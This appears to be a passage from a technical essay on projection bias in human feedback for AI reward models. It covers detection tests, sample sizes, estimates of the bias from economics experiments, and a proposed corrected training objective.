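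In some AI studies, people make choices about later conversations. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants finished a chat and then chose whether one of their future conversations would use the same chatbot or a different one. They knew the choice would take effect for a random 1% of them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one. People who have just enjoyed being agreed with might well overestimate how much they will want that next month, but their choice alone doesn't show whether they have.

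### What else the data must record

The analyst also needs to know each person's state when choosing and the same person's judgment when the occasion arrives. Repeated items, where the same person answers the same question twice, help show how much answers vary for reasons other than the bias.

If the dataset has timestamps but no measure of the rater's state, the analyst also needs the rater's time zone. A server in Virginia may record 18:00 when it is morning for a rater in Manila, so the timestamp alone can't be used to judge whether the rater was likely to be hungry. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of text and audio replies, recorded time zones, decision times, each comparison's position in the series of 20, and session length. An analyst could use those fields to look for signs of tiredness, though none of them measures it.

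Such records are rare. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) chose PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, partly because the more widely used datasets lack the repeated items or timing data the study needed.

### The pattern each cause would leave

If projection bias is the cause, people's forecasts should be right on average when they are in the state they are forecasting for. When they are in a different state, their forecasts should err towards what they prefer in that state. For example, the invented user picks the detailed reply for a rushed occasion 55% of the time when asked at leisure, but only 27% of the time when rushed. Other causes of forecast errors should produce different patterns.

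| Cause | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| Projection bias | Choices for the same later occasion lean towards the person's state when asked, and miss the later judgment in that direction |
| Preference drift | On-the-spot answers to repeated items move one way over weeks, even between days when the person is in the same state |
| Present bias | Choices for right now differ from choices for every later date, whatever the person's state |
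| Tiredness while judging | On-the-spot answers change as a session goes on and recover after a break |
| Random error | Repeated answers change in both directions about equally often, whatever the state, and more often on close pairs |
| No preference | Repeated answers agree little more often than chance, even when the options plainly differ |

Real data will mix these patterns, and some are easy to misread. Balanced changes, for example, look like random error, but projection bias also produces them if people are in a random state each time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled items from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels, and 80 of the items appeared twice without warning. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, about what chance would produce. The invented user's changes can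 balance too. This user switches towards brief replies after giving the first answer at leisure and the second in a rush, and towards detailed replies when the order is reversed. These changes cancel in the total, so the analyst can see the bias only after sorting them by state.

The other annotator used "annoying" for 5.6% of recent papers' items in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The increase could reflect a lasting change of standards or a bad mood on the second day. A record of the annotator's state might have helped to tell which it was.

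Leaning towards the present state isn't always a mistake either. Someone who is rushed today may have good reason to expect to be rushed tomorrow, so if they are asked only about "tomorrow", a choice that reflects their current state could be a very good forecast. We can check this only by comparing the choice with their later judgment.

Tiredness can make raters careless, so that their answers drift towards a coin flip or towards whichever option comes first. They may also project their tiredness at the same time, as Kaufmann assumes, so a tired rater might choose short answers for a morning when they will have plenty of energy. To detect projection, the analyst needs both tired and rested people to make choices for a time when they will be rested. A change in on-the-spot answers late in a session isn't enough to show it.

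Present bias may be about as large as projection bias, so an analyst who compares only "now" with "later" could confuse them. Augenblick and Rabin separated the two in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many dull transcription tasks to do, and when. Participants wanted 10–12% fewer tasks if the work was immediate than if it fell on any future date. A separate reduction of 4–12% was evidence of projection bias. The simplest way to exclude present bias is to compare choices about the same future date from people in different states.

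Projection bias is harder to check for when tastes change permanently, because nobody can become a beginner again. The best available check is whether people's early forecasts of their later tastes fall between their early and later tastes. Even if they do, the cause could be ignorance of what the later state is like rather than projection bias.

### How often people repeat their answers

Some inconsistency is normal even in a person whose tastes never change. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers answer A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability

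p² + (1 − p)².

If p is 0.8, that is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%.

This happens to be the agreement rate in one of the few retests of ordinary answer comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons.

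| First answer | Same reply preferred after three days |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Fixed tastes and ordinary Bradley–Terry noise could produce all of these figures. A person who picks their favorite 85% of the time would give the same answer twice about 74% of the time, and one who picks it 71% of the time would repeat their answer about 59% of the time. The sample is very small, so the difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance, though it is in the expected direction. Some of the "disagreements" may also be switches to the "about the same" option.

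The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences. That's reasonable for getting a cleaner signal, but it would be a bad idea to do this before checking for projection bias. A modest bias towards the present state is most likely to flip a choice when the two options are close, so discarding slight preferences removes many of the labels where the bias would show.

People can be much more consistent than this on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point, though different annotators still disagreed with each other quite a lot. Perhaps judging similarity depends less on what a person wants at the time.

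People can give inconsistent preferences within minutes when the question changes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and asked them to both rate and rank four models after the same conversations. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. An analyst who compares ratings from March with rankings from June will therefore find many differences that are unrelated to the passage of time.

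### What the PRISM repeats can and cannot show

Ghafouri and colleagues provide the most detailed study of inconsistent answers in preference data. They argue that people often give ratings without holding any preference, as survey researchers have found for decades. To look for this in PRISM, they represented the prompts' meanings numerically and found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored replies to very similar prompts. In 136 of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then kept only the pairs with the same prompt, reply and model. The scores in the remaining 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average.

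They sorted the 44 by hand. For each one they considered the type of content, how good the reply was, the pattern of scores, whether different standards of judgment might conflict, and whether anybody could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
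| Problem with the measurement | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% figure applies only to pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues selected for being inconsistent. They say the method can't show how common empty labels are overall. The categories also depend heavily on their judgment of the content. They put all 18 pairs about generic exchanges into "no preference", reasoning that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting. That seems fair for most greetings, but someone might find a chirpy "Hi there!" irritating on a bad day and pleasant on a good one, and the method can't detect this.

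For the same reason, we can't use the 44 pairs to test for projection bias. PRISM participants rated replies they had just read, so they weren't predicting a later taste. The classification uses the content and the scores, but we have no measure of the rater's state and no later judgment to check a forecast against. A person whose scores depended entirely on their mood would still be placed in one of the same four categories. So the single "real but unsettled" case is no evidence of how often real preferences change with state.

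Some of the repeats may come from the same occasion. After the opening turn, PRISM participants saw two replies from their chosen model at every turn, as *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) also describes, and a model can produce the same short reply twice. One of the 44 pairs is a polite reply to a user's thanks for investment advice, scored 100 and 50. It seems to come from the middle of a conversation, so the two copies could have appeared side by side. This is a guess from the published examples, and grouping the ratings by conversation and turn would show whether it is right.

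In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Dropping raters whose answers change with their state could similarly shift the learned reward, and would also remove the evidence of projection bias they provide.

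### Whether tastes for AI behaviour change at all

Projection bias can't distort a reward if people want the same things from an AI system in every state. Their broad wishes seem stable. Kirk and colleagues showed the returning PRISM participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. But people may be inclined to agree with their own words, and their tastes in particular replies could change a lot even if they still agree with a general statement such as "be honest and concise".

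The best evidence of such movement is a four-week trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to act like a friend, and assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to every weekday. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 higher for engagement than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell for the friendly versions and rose for the distant ones, while helpfulness ratings stayed about the same.

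A change like this would matter for pairwise labels, because one style lost ground to another. If a typical participant had an α of 0.4 and was asked on the first day about the twentieth session, they would predict a lead of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 11 = 6.8 points. But nobody in the trial made that prediction. The trial shows that first impressions overstate later enjoyment, which a developer should know whether or not users can predict this. It doesn't settle which of users' later preferences to serve, since 23% of participants showed signs of wanting the AI more while liking it less.

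Other trials found changes that would largely cancel out when two replies are compared. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Participants found the chatbot more competent and useful as the days went by, and felt closer to it, but the trend was about the same whether or not it used personal information about them. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were didn't change. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants felt increasingly understood, and that this feeling grew faster with the agreeable chatbot. Most other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly.

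Exposure can also change when people want to use AI at all. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 981 people whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose by 11.6 points among those assigned daily conversations about personal topics and by 9.5 points among those free to discuss anything, but hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics. The topics were assigned at random, so the conversations probably caused the difference. This looks like preference drift. There could also be projection bias if people failed to foresee the change, but the researchers didn't ask them to predict it.

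All of these trials concern exposure over days or weeks. None compares the same people's tastes when hurried and unhurried, or tired and rested, which are the states where correction is least controversial. Hurry probably affects how long a reply people want, but that is an assumption. A developer should test it first, because the test needs only on-the-spot comparisons and a record of each person's state at the time.

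### How many people a check needs

Suppose a developer wants to compare forecasts about the same occasion from people in two different states. For a test at 5% significance with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that choose a given option. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

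In the snack experiment, 42% of hungry people and 26% of sated people chose an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be sated. Detecting that gap takes

7.84 × (0.2436 + 0.1924) / 0.16² ≈ 134 people per group.

The experiment had 50 participants per group, so this comparison alone would have detected the gap only about 40% of the time. Read and van Leeuwen could show an effect of present hunger because they also had the other two groups.

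Detecting a weaker bias requires far more people. If α were only 0.1, present hunger would add a tenth of the 52-point difference between hungry and sated tastes, and the hungry group's share would be 31.2% instead of 42%. The developer would need about 1,180 people per group. Applying the same α to the log-odds, as the Bradley–Terry model implies, gives a share of 30.7% and raises the requirement to about 1,450 people per group.

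Hunger has a large effect on snack choices, but being in a hurry may have a smaller effect on choices between replies. If the share of people choosing detailed replies differs by only 20 points between two states, even an α of 0.3 produces a gap of only 6 points. Detecting that gap from a baseline of 26% takes about 890 people per group.

Asking the same people in both states takes fewer people. Suppose 23% of them choose the detailed reply only when asked at leisure and 7% only when asked in a rush, which is again a gap of 16 points. About 90 people answering twice would be enough, compared with 268 in two separate groups. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide some of the bias.

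Extra labels from the same person help less than labels from new people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each person gives ten labels in one state, and those labels have a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 2.8 times as many labels. Instead of 134 independent answers per group, the developer needs about 375 labels from 38 people.

A large dataset can still be too small for this check. If 2% of 100,000 comparisons are about a rushed occasion, and raters were themselves rushed for a tenth of those, the analyst has 1,800 forecasts made at leisure and 200 made in a rush. Even if every label came from a different person, the comparison would almost always detect a gap of 16 points but would miss a gap of 5.2 points about two-thirds of the time.

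## Estimating the size of the bias

A check can show that forecasts lean towards people's present state, but correcting them requires knowing by how much. Economists estimate this with structural estimation. They write down an explicit model of how people decide, then find the parameter values that best reproduce people's choices. *Structural Behavioral Economics* (DellaVigna, 2018) presents the method as an extension of the simple calculations that behavioral economists have long used to test whether a theory gives sensible magnitudes. For projection bias, the parameters are α and people's tastes in each state. The snack experiment is small enough to work out by hand.

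### Solving for α with the snack figures

We first convert each group's share of unhealthy choices, p, into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because log-odds equal differences in utility under the Bradley–Terry rule.

| Group | Unhealthy choices | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry both times | 78% | 1.266 |
| Hungry when choosing, sated at delivery | 42% | −0.323 |
| Sated when choosing, hungry at delivery | 56% | 0.241 |
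| Sated both times | 26% | −1.046 |

If we again treat the choices of people whose hunger didn't change as their true tastes, the gap between hungry and sated tastes is 1.266 + 1.046 = 2.312.

According to the projection formula, people who were hungry when choosing for a sated moment reported

−0.323 = (1 − α) × (−1.046) + α × 1.266,

which gives α = (1.046 − 0.323) / 2.312 = 0.31. People who were sated when choosing for a hungry moment reported

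0.241 = (1 − α) × 1.266 + α × (−1.046),

which gives α = (1.266 − 0.241) / 2.312 = 0.44. Working directly in percentages gives almost the same answers, 0.31 and 0.42, though the two scales can diverge more when shares are close to 0% or 100%.

If a single α applies in both directions, these two numbers should be equal. The model has three unknowns (two tastes and α) and there are four shares, which leaves one share as a small test of the model. With 50 people per group, the difference of 0.13 has a standard error of about 0.27, so it could easily be due to chance. Fitting one α to all four groups gives 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The experiment is therefore compatible with a single α, but also with a large difference between the two directions.

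If the difference is real, full people are worse at imagining hunger than hungry people are at imagining being full, which is the opposite of what one might expect. A developer who found a similar difference between calm and hurried users would need one α for calm users predicting their preferences when hurried and another for hurried users predicting their preferences when calm.

The single-α model is also easy to fit, because it is a logistic regression in which hunger at delivery and hunger when choosing each add a fixed amount to the log-odds. In the snack data, hunger at delivery adds 1.44 and hunger when choosing adds 0.87, so α is 0.87 / (0.87 + 1.44) = 0.38. Because α is a ratio, the estimate still holds if people choose more erratically than the basic Bradley–Terry rule implies, as long as they are equally erratic in every group.

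However, the calculation treats 50 people as one person. Suppose half of a developer's users have no projection bias and the other half have an α of 0.8. All of them share the invented user's tastes, +2 for detailed replies at leisure and −1 when rushed. If they were asked at leisure about a rushed occasion, 54% would choose the detailed reply. This implies an α of 0.38, which is wrong for both groups. The developer would need several forecasts from each person to discover the two groups.

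### What the data must contain

α is identified if data from enough people could separate it from tastes. Suppose the developer asks the invented user only at leisure, and the user reports +2 for leisured occasions and +0.2 for rushed ones. Those answers fit an α of 0.4 and a true rushed taste of −1, but they also fit an α of 0 and a rushed taste of +0.2, or an α of 0.7 and a rushed taste of −4. Asking more such users only at leisure wouldn't show which combination is correct.

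Asking about only one kind of occasion, even in both states, is not enough to estimate the bias either. The user's forecast for a rushed occasion falls from +0.2 when they are leisured to −1 when they are rushed. That drop of 1.2 is α times the gap between leisured and rushed tastes, so it could come from a small bias and a large gap or from a large bias and a small gap.

Asking people in both states about both kinds of occasion makes it possible to estimate the bias, because the matched answers show the gap between what people predict they will want and what they do want. A later decision can also show this gap if it reflects what the person wanted when the time came. Grubb and Osborne (2011), in *Cellular Service Demand*, inferred how much customers expected to use their phones from the price plans they chose, then compared those expectations with the customers' bills. Customers underestimated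 how much their taste for calling would vary from month to month. Grubb and Osborne call this projection bias, but they use the term more broadly, because a customer can underestimate variation without their prediction being skewed towards their taste on the day they sign up.

Even when the data identify α, the estimate may be imprecise. DellaVigna shows that, in a simple case, a parameter's standard error is the standard error of the observed quantity divided by how strongly that quantity responds to the parameter. Here the observed quantity is the log-odds of a forecast, which responds to α in proportion to the gap in tastes. The 42% in the snack experiment has a standard error of 0.29 in log-odds. Dividing by the gap of 2.31 gives a standard error of 0.12 for α, which rises to 0.16 after allowing for uncertainty about the tastes themselves. If being rushed only lowered the share of people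 who prefer detailed replies from 60% to 40%, the gap would be 0.81 and the standard error for α would be 0.35, treating tastes as known. If the state doesn't affect tastes, the data contain no information about α.

### What breaks identification

The analyst may misjudge people's states, which can distort the estimate of α. Suppose the true α is 0.4, and calendars show accurately who will be rushed on the later occasion, but the analyst misjudges whether one person in five is rushed when asked. The measured effect of the current state shrinks by two fifths, and the estimate falls to about 0.29. If the records were equally unreliable about both states, both effects would shrink and their ratio would be about right. The snack experiment inferred hunger from the time of day on both occasions, so this problem is less of a concern there.

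A persistent state can distort the estimate because the user's current state then helps predict their future one. Suppose a user with the same tastes but no projection bias has a 70% chance of being rushed next week if they are rushed today and a 30% chance if they aren't. When asked about "next week", they should value detail at 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1 if they are rushed and at 1.1 if they are at leisure. An analyst who assumes that the chance of being rushed next week doesn't depend on today's state will interpret the difference of 1.2 as an α of 0.4. Asking about a specific occasion and saying how busy it will be avoids this error.

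Present bias distorts the estimate most when the analyst uses a later decision as the standard. In the second round of the snack experiment, people chose again for immediate eating, and most who had asked for fruit switched. The switching rates imply that roughly 94% of those who had been hungry when first choosing, and 77% of those who had been sated, ended up with something unhealthy. Treating those shares as true tastes would give an α of about −1 for the hungry group and 1.6 for the sated group, both impossible under the formula. Present bias had moved both groups toward unhealthy snacks, and the model had no parameter for it. An analyst can add one, or compare only choices made in advance, as the calculation by hand did.

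The estimate can also be wrong if different kinds of people answer in each state. Suppose nobody has projection bias, but the people who answer at leisure value detail at +2 when at leisure and −1 when rushed, while those who answer in a rush are habitually busy and value it at +1 when at leisure and −2 when rushed. The matched answers are then +2 and −2, a gap of 4. The leisured group's forecast for a rush is −1, which implies an α of (−1 + 2) / 4 = 0.25. The busy group's forecast for leisure is +1, which also implies 0.25. The true α is 0, but the spare-share test can't catch the error because the two estimates agree. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch avoided this problem in their counting experiment by randomly assigning people to be fresh or tired when they answered. A developer can randomize when people are asked, or ask the same people in both states.

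### Winter clothes ordered from a catalog

The best-known estimate of α outside the laboratory comes from *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007). The paper uses data on orders of cold-weather items, which customers can return after delivery, so the records contain both a forecast and a later decision about the same item.

Customers were 3.95% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. This increase is relative, so if one item in seven were normally returned, it would amount to about six extra returns per thousand orders. The result makes sense if the cold led some customers to overestimate how much they would value the item later. Otherwise, one might expect fewer returns, since people who order a coat in bitter weather presumably need one.

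A simplified example shows how returns can reveal α. Suppose a parka costs $100. It is worth $90 to a customer in the weather they will usually wear it in, and would be worth $130 if every day were as cold as today. A customer with projection bias values it at 90 + 40α dollars, so they order it only if α is more than 0.25. If it arrives on an ordinary day, they see that it isn't worth the price, and return it if the postage and trouble come to less than $10. A customer who values the parka at $120 in ordinary weather keeps it. Cold days bring in more customers who overvalue the parka, so more of the parkas ordered on those days are returned.

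How steeply they rise depends on α, but also on how much the cold changes the parka's value and how many customers are close to indifferent. The 3.95% therefore can't be converted into an α without a model of those other factors. Conlin and colleagues built one and fitted it by maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. *Naivete, projection bias, and habit formation in gym attendance* (Acland and Levy, 2013) reports that the resulting point estimates of α ranged from 0.31 to 0.50.

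The later decision is an imperfect measure of taste, because a customer who keeps a parka is also predicting how much they will wear it. If the parka arrives on another very cold day, the customer will overvalue it again and keep it. An analyst who treated every kept item as a good choice would miss these mistakes. Salience could also lead people to order on cold days and return the items later, as with the convertibles.

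A setting in an AI assistant that users can reverse would produce similar data. The developer could check whether users who switched on detailed replies in unusually quiet weeks were more likely to switch them off again. But many users never revisit their settings, so an unchanged setting is less informative than a customer's decision to keep a parka after handling it.

### Electricity prices in Norway

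Filippini and Garnache (2026), in *Projection Bias in Durable Goods Investment*, find a heavier weight on the present, though for prices rather than tastes. During the European energy crisis of 2022–2023, electricity became far more expensive in some parts of Norway than in others, and they compared rooftop solar installations in municipalities on either side of this divide. New solar capacity rose by an average of 556% a year in the municipalities exposed to high prices relative to the others, and the number of installations rose by 458%. They used a small structural model to infer from this response that households put about 70% of the weight on current prices when judging the long-run profits from panels.

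Filippini and Garnache estimate in a conference abstract that the error cost between €110 million and €212 million, because households overestimated what a typical system would earn.

If electricity normally costs 100 and the crisis raises it to 300, a 70% weight on the crisis price means households expect a price of 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 100 = 240 over the life of the panels. This has the same form as the projection formula, with prices in place of tastes. But as with the German solar buyers, the mistake is about the world, not the household's own tastes.

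Forecasting prices also differs from forecasting hunger because today's price is useful evidence. Nobody in 2022 could be sure how long the crisis would last. Suppose a well-informed household would have put 50% of the weight on current prices. A household that put 70% on them would be only two fifths of the way from that forecast to assuming that prices would not change, so its α would be 0.4. The estimated bias therefore depends on what the analyst thinks people should have expected.

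### Tedious work

Studies of effort don't give a clean estimate of α either. Kaufmann's paper is theoretical, so the α of 0.5 it gives a student, Anna, is only an illustration. Her case does show what an observer could infer from a broken plan.

Anna planned to study for six hours and stopped after three. Her boredom grows in proportion to the hours worked, so the ratio of actual to planned hours is 1 − α, and an observer could infer that α is 0.5. If her boredom instead grew with the square of the hours, the ratio would be the square root of 1 − α, and the same plan and outcome would imply an α of 0.75. DellaVigna calls quantities like the rate at which boredom grows incidental parameters. Researchers have no particular interest in them but need them to estimate the parameter they care about.

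In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin varied the wage so they could estimate how quickly unpleasantness rises with additional tasks, instead of assuming it. If a slightly higher wage makes people willing to do many more tasks, the unpleasantness must be rising slowly. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that, on average, present bias led people to give future costs and benefits 83% of the weight they otherwise would have.

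To convert the separate 4–12% reduction that they attributed to projection bias into an α, we need to know how much tiredness changes how much work people want to do right now. If tired people would do 20% less work right now and plan 8% less for a day when they will be rested, α is about 0.4. If they would do 40% less right now, the same 8% implies an α of about 0.2.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch give enough figures for a rough estimate of the bias. Fresh workers forecast that they would do about 22 more rounds for $3 when tired, but once tired they were willing to do only 17. By the economists' rough calculation, fresh workers would have done about 26 for that money. The forecast therefore lies 5/9 of the way from the tired answer to the fresh one, which puts the bias at about 0.56. But another group of tired workers, who had made no forecast, were willing to do about 20. Using 20 instead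 of 17 as the tired answer lowers the estimate to about 0.33.

The same conversion fails for predictions about other people. Fresh predictors guessed that tired workers would do about 31 rounds for $3, which is more than even fresh workers would have done. No α between 0 and 1 can produce that guess. The fresh predictors' uncertainty about the task helps to explain it, and the same uncertainty probably inflates the estimates for people predicting their own behavior too. (The conversion also blends numbers of rounds, while the economists' model blends the cost of effort.)

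Assumptions about present bias can also affect such estimates. Researchers often assume that people foresee their impatience equally well for money and for work. An online experiment by Cerrone (2026) shows that this assumption can distort estimates of the main parameters. It could also distort estimates of projection bias based on overoptimistic work plans, since people who don't foresee their impatience also plan more work than they do.

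### A gym habit that may not have existed

Acland and Levy's gym study gives the highest estimate. They wrote down their model before running the experiment and chose the treatments to identify its parameters. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they had never regularly gone to a gym. Everyone got $25 for one visit, so that having to find the gym wouldn't deter them later. A randomly chosen half could then earn another $100 by going twice a week for four weeks.

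Before and after those four weeks, participants predicted how often they would go to the gym in five later weeks. Acland and Levy also had them price coupons that paid $1 to $7 per visit during one of those later weeks. A person who expects to go three times should value a $2 coupon at about $6, so the price reveals a forecast that the person has a reason to make carefully.

Both groups were far too optimistic, with early predictions between 2.5 and 5.5 times their actual attendance. Acland and Levy attributed this to people not foreseeing their own present bias, which should have affected both groups alike, so they looked for projection bias in how the predictions changed. Both groups became less optimistic over the month, but for weeks without a coupon, the paid group lowered its predictions by 0.394 fewer visits than the other group did, as if its members had been surprised that they liked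 the gym.

In the structural model, about a third of the paid group acquired a habit worth $2.60 per visit. Their early predictions implied a habit worth less than $0.25. They had therefore foreseen less than a tenth of the change, and

α = 1 − 0.25 / 2.60 ≈ 0.9.

A third of the paid group is only about 18 people, and the 95% confidence interval was wide enough to include the estimates from the catalog study.

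A later version of *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (Acland and Levy, 2014), accepted for publication, lowered the estimated gain in attendance from 0.256 to 0.188 visits a week. It described the results as consistent with projection bias but gave no structural estimate. März's *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* then traced the apparent habit to misreported statistics, and if the participants' taste for the gym never changed, they were right not to predict a change.

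The formula compares the change people foresaw with the change that happened, so if nothing changed, it divides by zero and their α is undefined, not 0. The comment is about the published article, and the 0.9 appears in the draft, but both are based on the same experiment, so the 0.9 is best left out of any average.

### Comparing the estimates

| Source | What people had to predict | Estimate of α | Main weakness |
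|---|---|---|---|
| Snack experiment | Taste in snacks when hungry or sated | 0.31 and 0.44 | Only 50 people in each group |
| Conlin and colleagues | Value of winter clothing | 0.31 to 0.50 | Keeping an item also involves a forecast |
| Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, rough conversion | Own willingness to work when tired | About 0.3 to 0.6 | Includes uncertainty about the task |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Willingness to do future tasks | Not directly comparable (4–12% fewer tasks) | Depends on how much tiredness changes immediate choices |
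| Filippini and Garnache | Long-run electricity prices | 0.7 | Measures beliefs about prices |
| Acland and Levy | Value of the gym after forming a habit | 0.9 | The habit may not have existed |

Three estimates come closest to measuring taste, and their uncertainty ranges overlap between about 0.3 and 0.5. For planning a pilot study, about 0.4 seems a reasonable guess for projection bias in both human and AI feedback. But I expect the agreement between the estimates is partly luck, because the uncertainty around each one is wide.

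Differences in α within that range can still change the sign of a forecast. The invented user, asked at leisure about a rushed occasion, would report −0.07 if their α matched that of the hungry snack choosers and +0.32 if it matched that of the sated ones.

The published margins of error also understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the model were right. DellaVigna gives an example from his own work on job seekers' loss aversion. One version of the model estimated the loss aversion parameter at 4.54, with a standard error of only 0.25. A fairly minor change in how the model described people's expectations raised the estimate to 16.9, with a similar fit to the data.

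There is little reason to expect a person's α for hunger or cold to match their α for hurry. People who use an assistant every day might learn how they feel about long replies when they are in a hurry, which would lower their α for hurry. The estimate also depends on which replies people compare. If hurry hardly changes people's taste for a formal tone, pairs that differ only in tone would provide almost no information about α.

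A developer would therefore have to estimate α from its own users, on the kinds of replies where their state matters. If the gap in tastes is as large as the one for snacks, estimating α to within about 0.1 requires roughly 160 people in each of the four groups. If being in a hurry only lowers the share of users who choose detailed replies from 60% to 40%, the same precision requires about 1,250 people in each group, or fewer if the same people answer in several states.

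## Correcting the reward model

With an estimate of α, a developer can work backwards from a forecast to the taste behind it. The invented user, asked at leisure, reported that a detailed reply would be worth +0.2 to them in a rush. If this user values detail at +2 when at leisure and has an α of 0.4, solving the projection formula for the missing taste gives

taste in the use state = (reported advantage − α × taste in the elicitation state) / (1 − α) = (0.2 − 0.4 × 2) / 0.6 = −1.

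Reward models learn from thousands of people and prompts at once, so the correction has to be part of training. No published method appears to do this for projection bias. The untested objective below puts the economists' formula inside the Bradley–Terry rule.

### A corrected training objective

Let r(x, y, s) be the reward for answer y to prompt x when the person is in state s. Suppose someone in elicitation state s′ chooses between answers A and B for use state s. Their chance of choosing A is

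P(A preferred) = σ( (1 − α) [r(x, A, s) − r(x, B, s)] + α [r(x, A, s′) − r(x, B, s′)] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns log-odds into a probability. The penalty for each label is the same as in ordinary training.

When someone judges a reply for immediate use, s and s′ are the same and α drops out, leaving the ordinary rule with the person's state as an extra input. Forecasts and on-the-spot judgments can therefore train the same model. If nobody knows which state the person will be in, the first bracket becomes an average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. After training, the developer scores answers with r(x, y, s) for the use state alone and omits the α term, because it is needed only to explain the labels.

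The same substitution works for direct preference optimization, which derives the reward from how much more likely the trained language model is than the starting model to produce an answer. The developer would include the state in the prompt and blend two of these differences. With either method, the finished system must be told or infer whether its user is in a hurry.

Two published proposals come close. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a reward that depends on the rater's state, but it has one state per label and no α. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a bias term for each annotator and splits it into a shared part and an individual deviation. A reward that depends only on the prompt and the answer can absorb the shared part, but it can't represent the deviations. Similarly, if everyone makes their forecasts in the same elicitation state, such as at leisure, all the labels share a bias towards the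 tastes people have in that state, and training will build that bias into the reward.

### The steps, and the data for each

1. **Sort the labels** into on-the-spot judgments, forecasts and rules that people want kept even if they later object. This requires the exact question and the occasion it was about. The rules stay out of the correction.
2. **Fit the state-dependent reward to the on-the-spot judgments.** This requires each rater's state, and plenty of judgments from every state that matters. The easiest way to supply the state is to write it into the prompt, but the developer should check that the model uses it. When Son and colleagues wrote each label's time step into the prompt, it barely helped. (Their test used a time step that never appeared in training, which is harder than recognizing a familiar state like hurry.)
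3. **Estimate α** from people who made forecasts in matched and mismatched states and later judged the same kind of occasion. Forecasts may also be more erratic than on-the-spot judgments, so the model needs a separate consistency multiplier for them. The matched forecasts reveal its size.
4. **Train on everything** with the corrected objective.
5. **Test the result** on judgments that people made during or after use, from people whose labels played no part in training.

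A developer can fit α jointly with the reward or fix it in advance. Joint fitting uses all the data, but a large neural network can fit the same labels in many ways, and α may compensate for an unrelated flaw. Fixing α from a small panel is easier to check, and the developer can then repeat the training with a low and a high value. For the user's reported +0.2, an α of 0.3 gives a corrected taste of −0.57 and an α of 0.5 gives −1.6. Any α above 0.1 makes the result negative, so the developer can be fairly confident that this user prefers a brief reply when in a rush, but not about how strong that preference is.

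Step 3 needs judgments from the use state, but a developer who has them for every question could train on them and ignore the forecasts. The correction is therefore useful only when some questions have these judgments and others have only forecasts. For example, a panel may have judged meeting summaries after reading them in a rush, while the only data on travel plans are forecasts. Using the panel's α for travel plans assumes that people project equally in both cases.

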